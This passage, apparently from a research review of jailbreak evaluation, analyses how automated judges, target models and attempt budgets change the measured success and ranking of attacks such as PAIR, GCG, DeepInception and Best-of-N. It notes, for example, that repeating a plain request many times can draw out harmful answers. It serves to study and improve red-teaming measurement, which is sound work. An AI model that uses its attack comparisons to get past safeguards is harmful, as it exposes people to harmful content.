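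The researchers also looked for a link between the judges' agreement and their accuracy across 100 harmful requests and found no reliable one. On several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels. The judges' average scores didn't clearly correlate with human ratings either. The audit included only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, so it probably understates how useful agreement is on ordinary data. It leaves out plain refusals, and when every judge recognizes one, they are nearly always right.

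In the Wan study, which also covers ordinary cases, the eight judges unanimously rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses, unanimously accepted 10, and disagreed on the other 112. Human labelers counted 48 responses as successes, and 39 of these were among the 112. The other nine were in the two unanimous groups, so at least one of the ten responses that every judge accepted was a failure by the human standard. Although the judges agreed on most responses, they disagreed on most of the successes, which determine the ASR.

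Panels can still work reasonably well. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a panel of three automated evaluators that agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 responses from 2026 frontier models. Of these, 400 came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, half of which the automated evaluation had counted as jailbreaks and half as failures. The other 200 were a random sample from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which the attacks rarely broke. This second group probably contains many easy refusals, which would raise the agreement. But even if all 66 disagreements fell among the roughly 200 responses counted as jailbreaks in the first group, people would have confirmed about two-thirds of those responses. That is well above what the audit would suggest, though it doesn't show that three evaluators did better than the best one alone.

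### Successes that judges miss

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that some judges mostly err by counting successful attacks as failures, the opposite of the main error discussed so far. Gao compared HarmBench's classifier with three small language models that were given a short prompt to act as judges. The comparison used 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set for its classifier, each labeled by three people. The last column of the table, calculated from Gao's figures, shows the share of the 596 responses that each judge counts as successes. A judge that matched the human majority exactly would count 45%.

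| Judge | Precision | True positive rate | Share counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

So a paper could report 53% or 3% for the same responses, depending on the judge. The two Qwen models rarely label a response a jailbreak, but when they do, they are nearly always right.

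Gao concludes that papers should prefer a dedicated classifier to a prompted model, but the data don't really support this as a general rule. The test set favored the classifier, the prompted models were small, and Gao did not tune the prompt. In Mu's comparison, two prompted judges running on a larger model beat the same classifier. The classifier also did much worse on Wan's data, where it found only 27 of the 48 successful jailbreaks, a true positive rate (TPR) of 56%.

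A judge's error rates on one set of responses may not hold on another, and this matters more for rankings than which judge is best. One reason is that judges react to style. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that changes that left a response's harmfulness untouched raised one judge's false negative rate (the share of real successes it misses) by as much as 0.24. *Judge Reliability Harness*, which presents a testing tool from the research organization RAND, reports that none of four judges was reliable across all four benchmarks, and that formatting, paraphrasing or extra length could each cause errors.

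Attacks often change the style of a response because many of them ask for a story, code or a particular format. The earlier attacks A and B have true success rates of 40% and 30%. Suppose a judge never counts a failure as a success and catches 90% of B's successes, so B scores 27%. If A's style lowers the judge's TPR from 90% to 66%, A scores 26.4% and ranks below B.

A validation set that lacks some of the attacks can't reveal this. Maple and colleagues calibrated their judges on human-labeled responses that include no examples of two attacks they later added to the benchmark. They also ran a third attack but left it out of the results after finding that a limitation of their evaluator affected it.

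The cutoff also affects how many successes a judge misses. One of the judges in the Wan study rates responses from 1 to 5. If a score of 3 or more counts as a success, its ASR on the GCG responses is 4.6%, the same as the human figure. If only a 5 counts, as in some papers, the ASR drops to 1.3%. Kappa at the lower cutoff is 0.65, so the totals match partly because the judge missed some successes and counted about as many failures as successes.

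### What a precision correction can repair

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes correcting each attack's ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision for that attack. If the raw ASR is 80% but only half of the responses the judge flagged were harmful, the corrected ASR is 40%. In the paper's main example, this correction moves Best-of-N, an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a request until one gets through, from first place to last, because its flagged responses were less likely to be harmful than those of the other attacks.

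For StrongREJECT's verdicts, this finding is better supported than the near-chance accuracy figures. Labeling only flagged responses makes accuracy look worse than it is on ordinary data, but measuring precision requires only flagged responses. They provide no information about the successes that StrongREJECT missed.

The correction has the same blind spot. When each request gets one response, precision is the share of real successes among everything the judge counts, or $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha/\mathrm{ASR}$, where $\alpha$ is the true success rate. Multiplying by the ASR gives

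$$\mathrm{ASR}\times\text{precision} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha$$

The correction removes the false positives, but the result is still too low because it equals the true attack success rate multiplied by the judge's true positive rate (TPR). The corrected ranking is right if the TPR is the same for every attack, but if the TPR varies, the correction can leave a wrong order in place or even create one.

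In Gao's figures, the correction lowers the rate from 53% to 44% for the HarmBench classifier, which misses almost no successes. The human rate is 45%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the correction lowers the rate from 8.4% to 7.9%. Gao recommends the correction for judges that flag too much and notes that it doesn't help with judges that miss successes.

Multiplying a judge's success rate by its precision can make a decent estimate worse. The JailbreakBench judge counted 85 of the 330 JailMeter-Eva responses as successes (25.8%), while the rate in the human labels was 22.1%. The judge missed 18 successes and counted 30 failures as successes, so its errors partly canceled out. Multiplying by precision removes the 30 false successes but doesn't add back the 18 missed ones, so the estimate falls to 16.7%, which is further from the human rate than the original 25.8%.

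Correcting the ASR of Best-of-N is also difficult because ASR is a share of requests, while precision is a share of responses. Suppose, for illustration, that Best-of-N has a raw ASR of 90% and a precision of 20%, and a rival attack has 60% for both. Multiplying ASR by precision gives 18% for Best-of-N and 36% for the rival, but this assumes one flagged response per successful request. If Best-of-N instead produced five, each with an independent 20% chance of being a real success, at least one would be real about 67% of the time. The attack would then succeed on about 60% of requests.

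Five answers to one request probably tend to fail for the same reason, so assuming they are independent is generous. The audit recommends collecting several flagged responses per request because a single one is weak evidence that Best-of-N has worked. In the invented example, the true rate for Best-of-N could be anywhere from 18% to 60%, depending on how similar the five responses are, and the rival's 36% falls inside that range.

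## Many attacks re-run under common conditions

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so studies that rely on them cover few attacks or few target models. Other studies run many attacks on the same requests and score the responses in several ways. Most of them lack human labels for the attacks they rank, so they can't show which ranking is right. They do show how much a ranking depends on the judge and how much on the target model.

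*GuidedBench* (Huang et al., ICLR 2026) compared six scoring methods on the same responses, and Nguyen and colleagues compared three. *PANDAGUARD* (Shen, Zhao et al., 2025) tested far more target models than the other papers, using a benchmark called PandaBench. *SoK* (Xu, Hu et al., 2026) surveyed the field and ran 13 attacks through an evaluation framework called Security Cube. It ranked the attacks with a single scoring procedure, so its ranking is more informative about target models than about judges.

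| Study | Attacks | Target models | Requests | Scoring of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 10 | 5 | 200 | Two keyword rules and four methods that use a language model |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 8 | 3 | 50 | A keyword rule, a classifier and a rubric |
| Shen and colleagues | 19 | 49 | 100 | A refusal-phrase rule and three language models with one prompt |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 | 10 | 200 | Two automated judges, with people settling disagreements |

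PandaBench reports 19 attacks, but its charts list 20. Six of GuidedBench's attacks are black-box, meaning they require only sending prompts and reading responses, and these ran on all five targets. The other four need access to a model's internals, so they ran only on the two open Llama models.

### Keyword rules against other judges

In GuidedBench, the refusal-keyword rule almost reversed the checklist's ranking of the black-box attacks. Nguyen and colleagues got a similar reversal with different requests, mostly different target models, and a rubric instead of a checklist. The table gives each attack's ASR averaged over their three models.

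| Attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context examples | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The in-context attack, which fills the prompt with example exchanges, ranks at or near the bottom under both the keyword rule and the rubric. The other seven attacks rank in almost exactly opposite order under the two scoring methods.

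The paper doesn't report rank correlations, but its figures give a Spearman correlation of about −0.46 between the keyword rule and the rubric, with tied attacks sharing the average of their ranks. The exact value means little because there are only eight attacks. Removing the in-context attack would change it to −0.94, and removing the translation attack would change it to −0.18. Two unrelated rankings could easily produce a correlation of −0.46 by chance.

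The same calculation gives 0.77 for the keyword rule and the classifier, and −0.55 for the classifier and the rubric. The trained classifier's results therefore agree more with those of the crude keyword rule than with those of the rubric. The number of attempts may explain part of the keyword ranking, because the top three attacks could each offer several responses per request, and the rule counted a success if any one of them lacked a refusal phrase.

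PandaBench is a much larger test. Its simplest judge checks whether a response begins with one of about 30 phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and counts any other response as a successful attack. Its main judge, GPT-4o, rates each response from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a success. The table shows the results for some of the attacks, averaged over all 49 models.

| Attack | GPT-4o judge | Refusal-phrase rule |
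|---|---|---|
| RandomSearch (searches for a suffix) | 24% | 51% |
| AIM (handwritten role-play template) | 15% | 34% |
| PastTense (rewords the request) | 13% | 71% |
| BETTER_DAN (handwritten role-play template) | 10% | 22% |
| PAIR | 6% | 75% |
| GPT4Cipher (puts the conversation in code) | 3% | 77% |
| No attack | 2% | 26% |
| ArtPrompt (draws words with keyboard characters) | 1% | 63% |

Across the 20 attacks in the charts, the rounded averages in the two columns are almost uncorrelated, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.04. GPT4Cipher ranks first under the phrase rule and close to last under GPT-4o. That would make sense if the target often answers in muddled code, which the phrase rule would count as a success because it rarely opens with an apology.

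The phrase rule also gives plain requests a score of 26%, higher than its scores for five of the attacks, as if those attacks made the models safer. Four of the five are handwritten templates that GPT-4o scores at 9% to 11%, compared with 2% for plain requests. Most of the 26% must come from responses that GPT-4o didn't rate as complete harmful answers, including any refusal that opens with words missing from the list.

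Shen and colleagues had no human labels for these responses, so their data alone can't show that GPT-4o's order is better. GPT-4o's cutoff is also strict, since an answer rated 9 counts as a failure. But keyword matching did worse than chance in the one study that compared judges with a human ranking of attacks, and it has disagreed with a language-model judge in three re-runs. Rankings based on refusal keywords are therefore very weak evidence about which attacks get useful answers.

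### Scoring against a checklist

GuidedBench's checklists are meant to leave the judge less room for interpretation. For the request to bake a sponge cake, the checklist would include up to three things that a useful answer has to name and up to three steps that it has to describe. One point might be "at least one raising agent, such as baking powder", and another "a way to tell when the cake is done, such as inserting a skewer".

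A language model then reads the request, the response and the list, and marks each point yes or no in a single pass. The examples are only illustrations, so an answer that mentions baking soda still earns the raising-agent point. Every point has the same weight because Huang and colleagues decided that ranking details by severity would be too subjective.

This method doesn't deduct points for disclaimers or award them for padding. But an answer can be useful in a way the list doesn't cover. For example, an answer that explains how to steam a sponge cake can't earn the point for oven temperature. Six safety experts reviewed the lists, which should have removed the worst gaps, but the method still depends on their idea of a good answer.

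The checklist scores are also much lower than those of other judges. The activation-editing attack SCAV scores 88.2% with StrongREJECT and 27.6% with the checklists. When Huang and colleagues added the checklist points to the requests, SCAV's checklist score rose to 81.5%, while its StrongREJECT score rose only to 94.8%. So the model could supply most of the missing details and had left them out because the original requests didn't ask for them. This complicates Huang and colleagues' argument that earlier benchmarks exaggerated the danger of jailbreaks.

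That change affected the ranking too. DeepInception, the attack with a science-fiction framing, scored about half as high as GPTFuzzer on the original requests (10.2% against 20.0%), but slightly higher with the points spelled out (52.0% against 51.7%).

### Language-model judges against each other

Huang and colleagues describe the rankings from the four language-model methods as broadly consistent. Besides the checklists, these are StrongREJECT, the HarmBench judging prompt and the judge that comes with the PAIR attack. The paper's table of average scores for the ten attacks makes it possible to calculate how consistent they are:

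| | Checklist | StrongREJECT | PAIR's judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 0.82 | | |
| PAIR's judge | 0.73 | 0.53 | |
| HarmBench prompt | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.98 |

"Broadly consistent" is fair for the HarmBench prompt and PAIR's judge, which produce nearly the same order, but it overstates the agreement between StrongREJECT and the HarmBench prompt. All four methods put SCAV and AutoDAN in the top two places, which accounts for much of the agreement. Those two attacks ran only on the Llama models, so their averages aren't strictly comparable with the rest. Among the six black-box attacks, which all ran on the same targets, the correlation between StrongREJECT and the HarmBench prompt falls to 0.14. That is little agreement, though six attacks are too few to show that the two judges disagree in general.

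The same language model, DeepSeek-V3, applied all four methods, so these differences come from the instructions and scoring rules. PandaBench holds the instructions fixed and changes the model. GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B rated responses with an identical prompt, but their verdicts agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41 to 0.45. Their agreement with the refusal-phrase rule was far lower (0.07 to 0.13). A paper that names its judging prompt but not its judge model therefore omits information that can affect the verdicts.

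Checklists seem to reduce this second problem. Huang and colleagues had three language models score every response and measured how much the scores for the same response varied. The average variance was 0.008 with the checklists and 0.043 to 0.045 with the other three methods. Some of that improvement arises because the checklists give many responses a score near zero, where there is little room to vary.

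Two experts labeled 700 randomly chosen cases. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with one on 97.1% of them and with the other on 94.9%, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other (93.4%). This is good evidence that a language model can do the scoring, but it doesn't test whether the checklists contain the right points.

### Which failures get counted as successes

To find out where the judges go wrong, Huang and colleagues had another language model, Doubao, pick out five kinds of failed response. For the cake request they would look like this:

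- **Inconsistent content:** The model says it would love to help, then refuses and gives no recipe.
- **General advice:** It declines to give a recipe but offers some thoughts on kitchen hygiene.
- **Invalid rephrasing:** It explains that baking a cake requires knowing how cakes are baked.
- **Garbled text:** It repeats "Sure!" until it runs out of space.
- **Misunderstanding:** It explains how to slice a cake.

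The table gives the false positive rate (FPR) of each scoring method on each kind.

| Failed response | Refusal keywords | Agreeable keywords | HarmBench prompt | StrongREJECT | PAIR's judge | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent content | 8% | 85% | 31% | 22% | 17% | 6% |
| General advice | 36% | 62% | 13% | 25% | 10% | 9% |
| Invalid rephrasing | 88% | 34% | 64% | 17% | 17% | 5% |
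| Garbled text | 74% | 45% | 36% | 11% | 15% | 4% |
| Misunderstanding | 73% | 66% | 22% | 39% | 12% | 7% |

Uneven judge errors like these can reverse a ranking. If one attack always got an invalid rephrasing and another always got general advice, neither would ever work. The HarmBench prompt would still score them at about 64% and 13%, while StrongREJECT would score them at 17% and 25%. The two judges would rank the attacks in opposite orders because they differ in how often they wrongly accept each kind of failed answer.

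The checklist column needs some caution because the table covers only failures, and a judge that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues don't report a matching true positive rate, so readers can't tell how many useful answers the checklists reject. A language model selected the failures, and a few of them contained some harmful information. The HarmBench figures come from DeepSeek-V3 using HarmBench's judging prompt, not from HarmBench's own fine-tuned classifier.

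### Why particular attacks gain or lose

Translation attacks score higher with judges that accept off-topic answers. MultiJail, the translation attack in GuidedBench, scores 26.0% with the HarmBench prompt and 4.8% with the checklists, and Huang and colleagues found that its responses often drifted from the original request. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, many responses only translated the request back into English. Under the StrongREJECT instructions, which they reprint, a response with no specific useful information counts as a refusal and scores zero. That would explain why translation comes last under the rubric. The preference-trained classifier may react to the harmful wording of the translated request.

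A related problem affects DRA, an attack that disguises a request in a form the target has to reconstruct. In many responses, the target focuses on the reconstruction and never answers the request. DRA scores 47.1% with the HarmBench prompt, almost level with GPTFuzzer, but 13.2% with the checklists.

DeepInception's answers are embedded in a long story, and its rank depends on the judge. It is seventh of ten with the checklists, ninth with the HarmBench prompt and last with PAIR's judge. It ties for sixth with StrongREJECT, whose prompt includes an instruction to ignore irrelevant content. Huang and colleagues say that the padding distracts judges without a checklist and lowers DeepInception's ASR. Their figures show a lower rank with two of the other three language-model judges, but all three give DeepInception a higher score than the checklists do.

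Disclaimers have a similar effect on PAIR, because the responses it elicits often include safety warnings or an educational framing. PAIR ranks seventh with the HarmBench prompt, but fourth with the checklists and third with StrongREJECT, which instructs the judge to disregard most disclaimers. It ranks only sixth with the judge its own inventors built, so at least in this case, using the inventors' judge doesn't improve an attack's ranking.

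Warnings affect keyword rules even more, because these rules can count a complete answer as a refusal if it mentions that something is "illegal". On the model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues' rubric counted the persuasion attack as successful on all 50 requests, while the keyword rule counted only 46, even though keyword rules usually overcount successes.

FSJ, another attack that uses example exchanges, shows the largest mismatch in GuidedBench. It scores 36.3% with the HarmBench prompt, ahead of both GCG and PAIR, but 0.8% with the checklists, where it ranks last. Huang and colleagues don't explain the gap. The HarmBench prompt tends to accept rephrased requests and garbled text, which could produce a gap this large, but someone would have to read the responses to FSJ to know whether it did.

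### The same judge on different target models

Changing the target model can reorder attacks as thoroughly as changing the judge. The next table uses only GuidedBench's checklist scores.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 20.73% | 36.72% | 0.65% | 2.86% | 37.68% |
| PAIR | 11.42% | 14.72% | 13.94% | 13.86% | 15.20% |
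| DRA | 26.22% | 27.84% | 0.00% | 2.53% | 5.43% |
| DeepInception | 18.16% | 4.94% | 0.56% | 6.33% | 13.41% |
| TAP (a branching version of PAIR) | 9.92% | 8.86% | 3.34% | 2.08% | 6.58% |
| MultiJail | 2.44% | 3.03% | 0.42% | 2.26% | 5.02% |
| SCAV | – | – | – | 34.72% | 17.63% |
| AutoDAN | – | – | – | 16.55% | 42.36% |

Besides the swap between SCAV and AutoDAN, the top black-box attack also changes with the target, and three different attacks lead on at least one. GPTFuzzer has the best average of the six, but PAIR easily beats it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2. PAIR's score varies little between targets, possibly because it tailors its prompts to each request and reply. GPTFuzzer uses handwritten templates, so a model that has learned to refuse them stops most of its attempts.

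The attack rankings on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have a Spearman correlation of −0.31. Some of that disagreement is noise, because four of the six attacks score below 1% on Claude, too low for their order to be meaningful. Huang and colleagues estimate that a 95% interval for an ASR on their 200 requests is about 6 points wide on average, and say that gaps between attacks typically exceed 10 points. But when the black-box attacks are ranked by their average ASR, neighbors are always less than 6 points apart, and PAIR leads DRA by 1.4 points.

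A weak target model can also change which attack ranks first. Under Nguyen and colleagues' rubric, the persuasion attack comes first with an average of 52.7%, against 37.3% for DeepInception. But that average includes 100% on Vicuna, which answered 24% of the requests without any attack. On the other two models, DeepInception averages 40% and the persuasion attack 29%.

PandaBench's overall leader, RandomSearch, has the opposite problem. It averages 24% over the 49 models, far ahead of the other attacks, but scores 0% on all four OpenAI models in the study with GPT-4o as judge. PastTense averages 13% overall and scores between 7% and 18% on those four. Someone who tested one of those models with the top-ranked attack overall would have found no successful jailbreaks.

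Xu and colleagues found the sharpest split of this kind. Their top three attacks are ReNeLLM, which hides a reworded request inside another task (66.6% on average), ActorBreaker, which spreads the request over a conversation (61.4%), and LLM-Adaptive, which optimizes a prompt for the target (57.7%). LLM-Adaptive scored 91% to 99% on six of the ten models and 0% to 5% on the other four, while ActorBreaker ranged from 25% to 80%. Which of these two attacks ranks higher depends on how many of the tested models resist LLM-Adaptive. Without Qwen2.5-Max, one of the four that do, LLM-Adaptive would lead 64% to 60%.

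To capture this, Xu and colleagues report a concentration index alongside the average. If an attack's success rates on $N$ models are $\mathrm{ASR}_1, \dots, \mathrm{ASR}_N$, the index is

$$\mathrm{CIPA} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{ASR}_j}\right)^2$$

The index is 0.1 for an attack that works equally well on all ten models and 1 for an attack that works on only one. Dividing 1 by the index gives roughly the number of models across which an attack's success is spread. LLM-Adaptive's index is 0.16, or about six models, and ActorBreaker's is 0.11, or about nine. The index doesn't measure how often an attack works, so it is useful only alongside the average success rate.

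The split in Security Cube also follows the age of the models to some extent. GPTFuzzer succeeded on 85% to 93% of requests against three of the four older models, but on only 1% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 9% against o1-mini, the two most resistant models in the study. ReNeLLM still succeeded on 80% and 69% of requests against those two. The attacks' average ranking on the four older models has a Spearman correlation of only 0.29 with their average ranking on these two, based on the published figures.

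This limits how far any of the four rankings applies today. The newest targets in these studies are Qwen3 models from the spring of 2025, and Nguyen and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. If attack rankings changed this much between the models of 2023 and early 2025, there is little reason to expect them to hold for the models of late 2026.

### What common conditions leave uncontrolled

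A shared harness makes attacks more comparable within a study, but not across studies, even when the attacks have the same names. SCAV is among GuidedBench's two best attacks, but in PandaBench it averages 2%, the same as no attack, probably because the two benchmarks use different attacks under that name. GuidedBench's SCAV edits the target's activations, which is impossible for the many closed models in PandaBench, and Shen and colleagues describe PandaBench's version as a way of constructing prompts. PandaBench also uses Llama 3.1 8B as the helper model for every attack that needs one, which is fair in one sense but may handicap attacks designed around a stronger helper.

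The model that judges attacks can also help produce them. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, Qwen3-30B wrote the persuasion attack's prompts and also applied the rubric under which that attack came first, an overlap they acknowledge. The overlap may be harmless, since the same model also guided PAIR, which finished sixth, but nobody has systematically checked its verdicts in this study against human labels.

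Security Cube has the most careful scoring of the four. GPT-4o and Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard, each judged every response, and student reviewers settled disagreements. But the reviewers never saw responses that both models misjudged in the same way, and automated judges often make the same mistakes.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran their full experiment only once, and they make no claim of statistical significance. Xu and colleagues report results for some of the same attacks, models and requests in two tables, and they don't explain why some of the numbers differ. AutoDAN-Turbo scores 18.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one table and 37.0% in the other, and PAIR scores 79.5% and 96.0% on Mistral 7B. If separate runs can vary by this much, the gap of about 4 points between ActorBreaker and LLM-Adaptive is too small to interpret.

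Xu and colleagues measured how much an attack's results vary from one prompt to the next. They had each attack generate ten prompts for each of 12 questions and calculated the standard deviation of the results for each question. A value of 0 means the ten prompts all worked or all failed, so an attack that never works counts as perfectly stable. The highest possible value is 0.5, when half of them work. LLM-Adaptive averaged 0.03. ReNeLLM, the attack with the highest average ASR, was the least stable at 0.44, which is about what an attack would get if a quarter or three quarters of its prompts worked on every question. Whether such an attack succeeds on a given request depends heavily on which prompt it produces and how many it is allowed to try.

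## How the number of attempts changes the ranking

The number of attempts matters for any attack whose outcome involves chance, not only for one as unstable as ReNeLLM. This includes randomness in how the target model picks its words. Even with a perfect judge, a weaker attack can rank above a stronger one if it gets more attempts.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an attack succeeds on a certain request with probability $p$ each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, two attempts both fail with probability $(1-p)^2$, and $K$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. Under best-of-K scoring, the request counts as a success unless every attempt fails, so

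$$\Pr(\text{success within } K) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

If $p$ is 0.01, each attempt works 1% of the time, but the probability that at least one works grows with the number of attempts. It is about 60% with 90 attempts, the number that JailbreakBench allows PAIR, and 98% with 392.

Judge errors accumulate in the same way. With the earlier hypothetical judge, which has a 1% false positive rate, a useless attack scored 39.5% with 50 attempts per request. With 392 attempts it would score 98%, higher than an attack that really works on 90% of requests with one attempt each. The score grows more slowly if the judge's errors are concentrated on the same few requests.

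The ranking can also reverse without any judge errors, because attacks differ in how they spread their chances over requests. In this invented example, attack A always works on 40% of the requests and never on the rest, while attack B has a 10% chance on every request:

| Attempts per request | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 5 | 40% | 41% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 50 | 40% | 99% |

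Extra attempts are worthless to A and very valuable to B, which takes the lead at five.

The example also shows why the formula applies only to a single request. Attack A succeeds on 40% of attempts on average, and putting 0.4 into the formula gives 92% for five attempts, but the true figure is still 40%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same effect in real data. On each separate problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over all problems improves much more slowly, because the hardest problems take many more attempts to solve.

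### Generation Exploitation against GCG

Generation Exploitation, an attack from 2023, leaves the request unchanged and varies how the target model samples its answer. It draws eight responses with each of 49 combinations of sampling settings, for a total of 392 responses per request. A scoring model picks the most promising response, and the judge evaluates only that one. The paper that introduced the attack compared it with GCG on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, running GCG's search for 500 steps and taking one response to the final prompt. Generation Exploitation scored 89% and GCG 31%, and the paper concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

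Chouldechova and colleagues use this case as their main example of two success rates that estimate different quantities. The 89% estimates how often at least one of 392 responses works, while the 31% estimates how often a single response works. If every request had the same chance of success, a rate of about 0.6% per response would be enough to reach 89% with 392 responses. They suggest that a more even comparison would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the suffixes it builds before its final one.

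They also re-ran the experiment to test whether the sampling settings mattered. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting, and added two higher temperatures. (Temperature controls how readily a model picks less likely words.) On Llama 2 13B, one-shot success stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but best-of-49 success rose with temperature. GCG's published one-shot rate was 31%, so it might well have beaten Generation Exploitation with one response each, though the two figures come from separate experiments.

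Best-of-49 success can rise even when the one-shot average stays flat. Suppose one request has a 40% chance of success per response and another has no chance. The average is 20%, and 49 attempts will break only the first request, for a best-of-49 rate of 50%. Suppose a higher temperature then changes the chances to 38% and 2%. The average is still 20%, but 49 attempts break the second request 63% of the time, which raises the expected best-of-49 rate to 81%. Chouldechova and colleagues found this pattern in their data. At higher temperatures, the chance of success fell for many requests and rose from practically zero to slightly above zero for others.

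The settings sometimes affect one-shot success. On the smaller Llama 2 7B, one-shot success rose more clearly with temperature, so part of the gain there came from the settings themselves.

### Repeating the request unchanged

Because repetition alone can produce many successes, an attack that uses 50 attempts should be judged by whether it beats 50 attempts at the plain request. Published comparisons don't always include that test. One large study of 17 attacks on eight models gave the attacks about 50 attempts per request but its no-attack baseline only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the study's 160 requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best attack scored 88% on that model, and most of the others scored less than 60%.

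Chouldechova and colleagues warn that the 83% and the 88% come from different judges and can't be compared directly, although they expect the judges to agree on most responses. There is also reason to doubt the 83% itself. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on the same model, with 50 different requests, 100 responses to each and a temperature of 0.8. In their main experiment, which used one response per request, none of the unchanged requests had succeeded under any of their three scoring methods. With 100 responses, the results were:

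| Scoring method | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 100% |
| Classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3 with the StrongREJECT rubric | 50% |
| Informal reading by one author | about 42% |

The classifier in this table and the judge that produced the 83% both come from the Generation Exploitation paper. The classifier's 80% here is nearly double the human reader's figure, and some of the responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. The 83% could be inflated in the same way, perhaps by more, since a temperature of 2.0 makes incoherent text more likely. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) sent unchanged requests to Llama 3.1 8B 1,000 times each and scored the responses with StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge. Success peaked at a temperature near 1.0 and dropped sharply above it as the responses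 stopped making sense.

Even so, a rise from 0% to between 42% and 50% without any attack is large, and some attacks don't clearly beat it. In Beyer and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, repeating each plain request 50 times succeeded for 46% of them. PAIR reached 36% with 50 responses per request, although the repeated requests appear to have been run at a higher temperature. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a best-of-K score for a new attack show that it beats plain repetition, and they suggest Best-of-N as a harder test.

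### Attacks that trade places

Nguyen and colleagues reversed a ranking on Vicuna by changing the budgets of DeepInception and the rewriting attack, which has the target model rephrase the request over several rounds. The scores are from the StrongREJECT rubric.

| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original budgets | 32% (one response) | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) |
| Revised budgets | 66% (five responses) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |

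Rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. This reversal can't be attributed to the attempt limit alone, because the revision also cut the number of separate searches from five to one. Each round of rewriting builds on the previous round, so an attack with one search has a single starting point and may spend all five rounds on a bad one. An experiment that isolated the limit's effect would have kept five searches and shortened them, or kept one search and lengthened it.

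The DeepInception half of the experiment is easier to interpret because only the number of responses changed. If all 50 requests had been equally vulnerable, the formula would give a success rate of 85% after five attempts. The observed rate was 66%, which suggests that some requests were much harder than others, as in the invented example.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of the budget alone in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They gave each attack up to 1,000 attempts at 159 HarmBench requests and calculated its success rate at every smaller budget. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the text, started behind ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write adversarial suffixes, but was ahead by 15 attempts. It led 83% to 67% at 200 attempts and 93% to 75% at 1,000. The requests, target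 and judge (HarmBench's classifier) stayed the same throughout.

A second automated judge gave Best-of-N a similar lead at 1,000 attempts, 89% to 72%. But the human audit described earlier found that Best-of-N's flagged responses were less likely to be harmful than those of other attacks, so judge errors may account for part of the lead. The result also depends on the target model. Against Llama 3.1 8B, ADV-LLM still led at 1,000 attempts, 100% to 98%, which is unsurprising because ADV-LLM was trained on the closely related Llama 3 8B.

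More attempts don't always change the ranking of attacks. Beyer and colleagues compared five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests, with one response and with 50. Success rates rose a great deal (GCG went from 32% to 65% on Llama 3.1 8B), but apart from ties, the order of the five attacks stayed the same on every model. The order of two models did change, because GCG worked less often on Gemma 3 1B (25%) than on Llama 3.1 8B (32%) with one response, but more often on Gemma (73%) than on Llama (65%) with 50. Both gaps are small for 100 requests, so this reversal is weaker evidence than the one on GPT-4.1-mini.

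Beyer and colleagues also checked whether the extra successes were just judge errors. Two people labeled 400 responses that the judge had accepted. They confirmed 59% of those from single-response runs and 54% of those where the judge had accepted only one of many responses to a request. Correcting for these errors lowers GCG's best-of-50 success rate on Llama 3.1 8B only from 65% to 62%, because the judge accepted several responses to most of the successful requests, and only one of them has to be a real success.

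That correction is probably too generous, because it relies on the errors being largely independent. If all the accepted responses to a request were right or wrong together, a precision of 59% would lower the 65% to about 38%. The corrected one-shot figures are also hard to explain, because they are only about a fifth lower than the originals, while a precision of 59% should lower them by two-fifths.

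### Success curves over budgets

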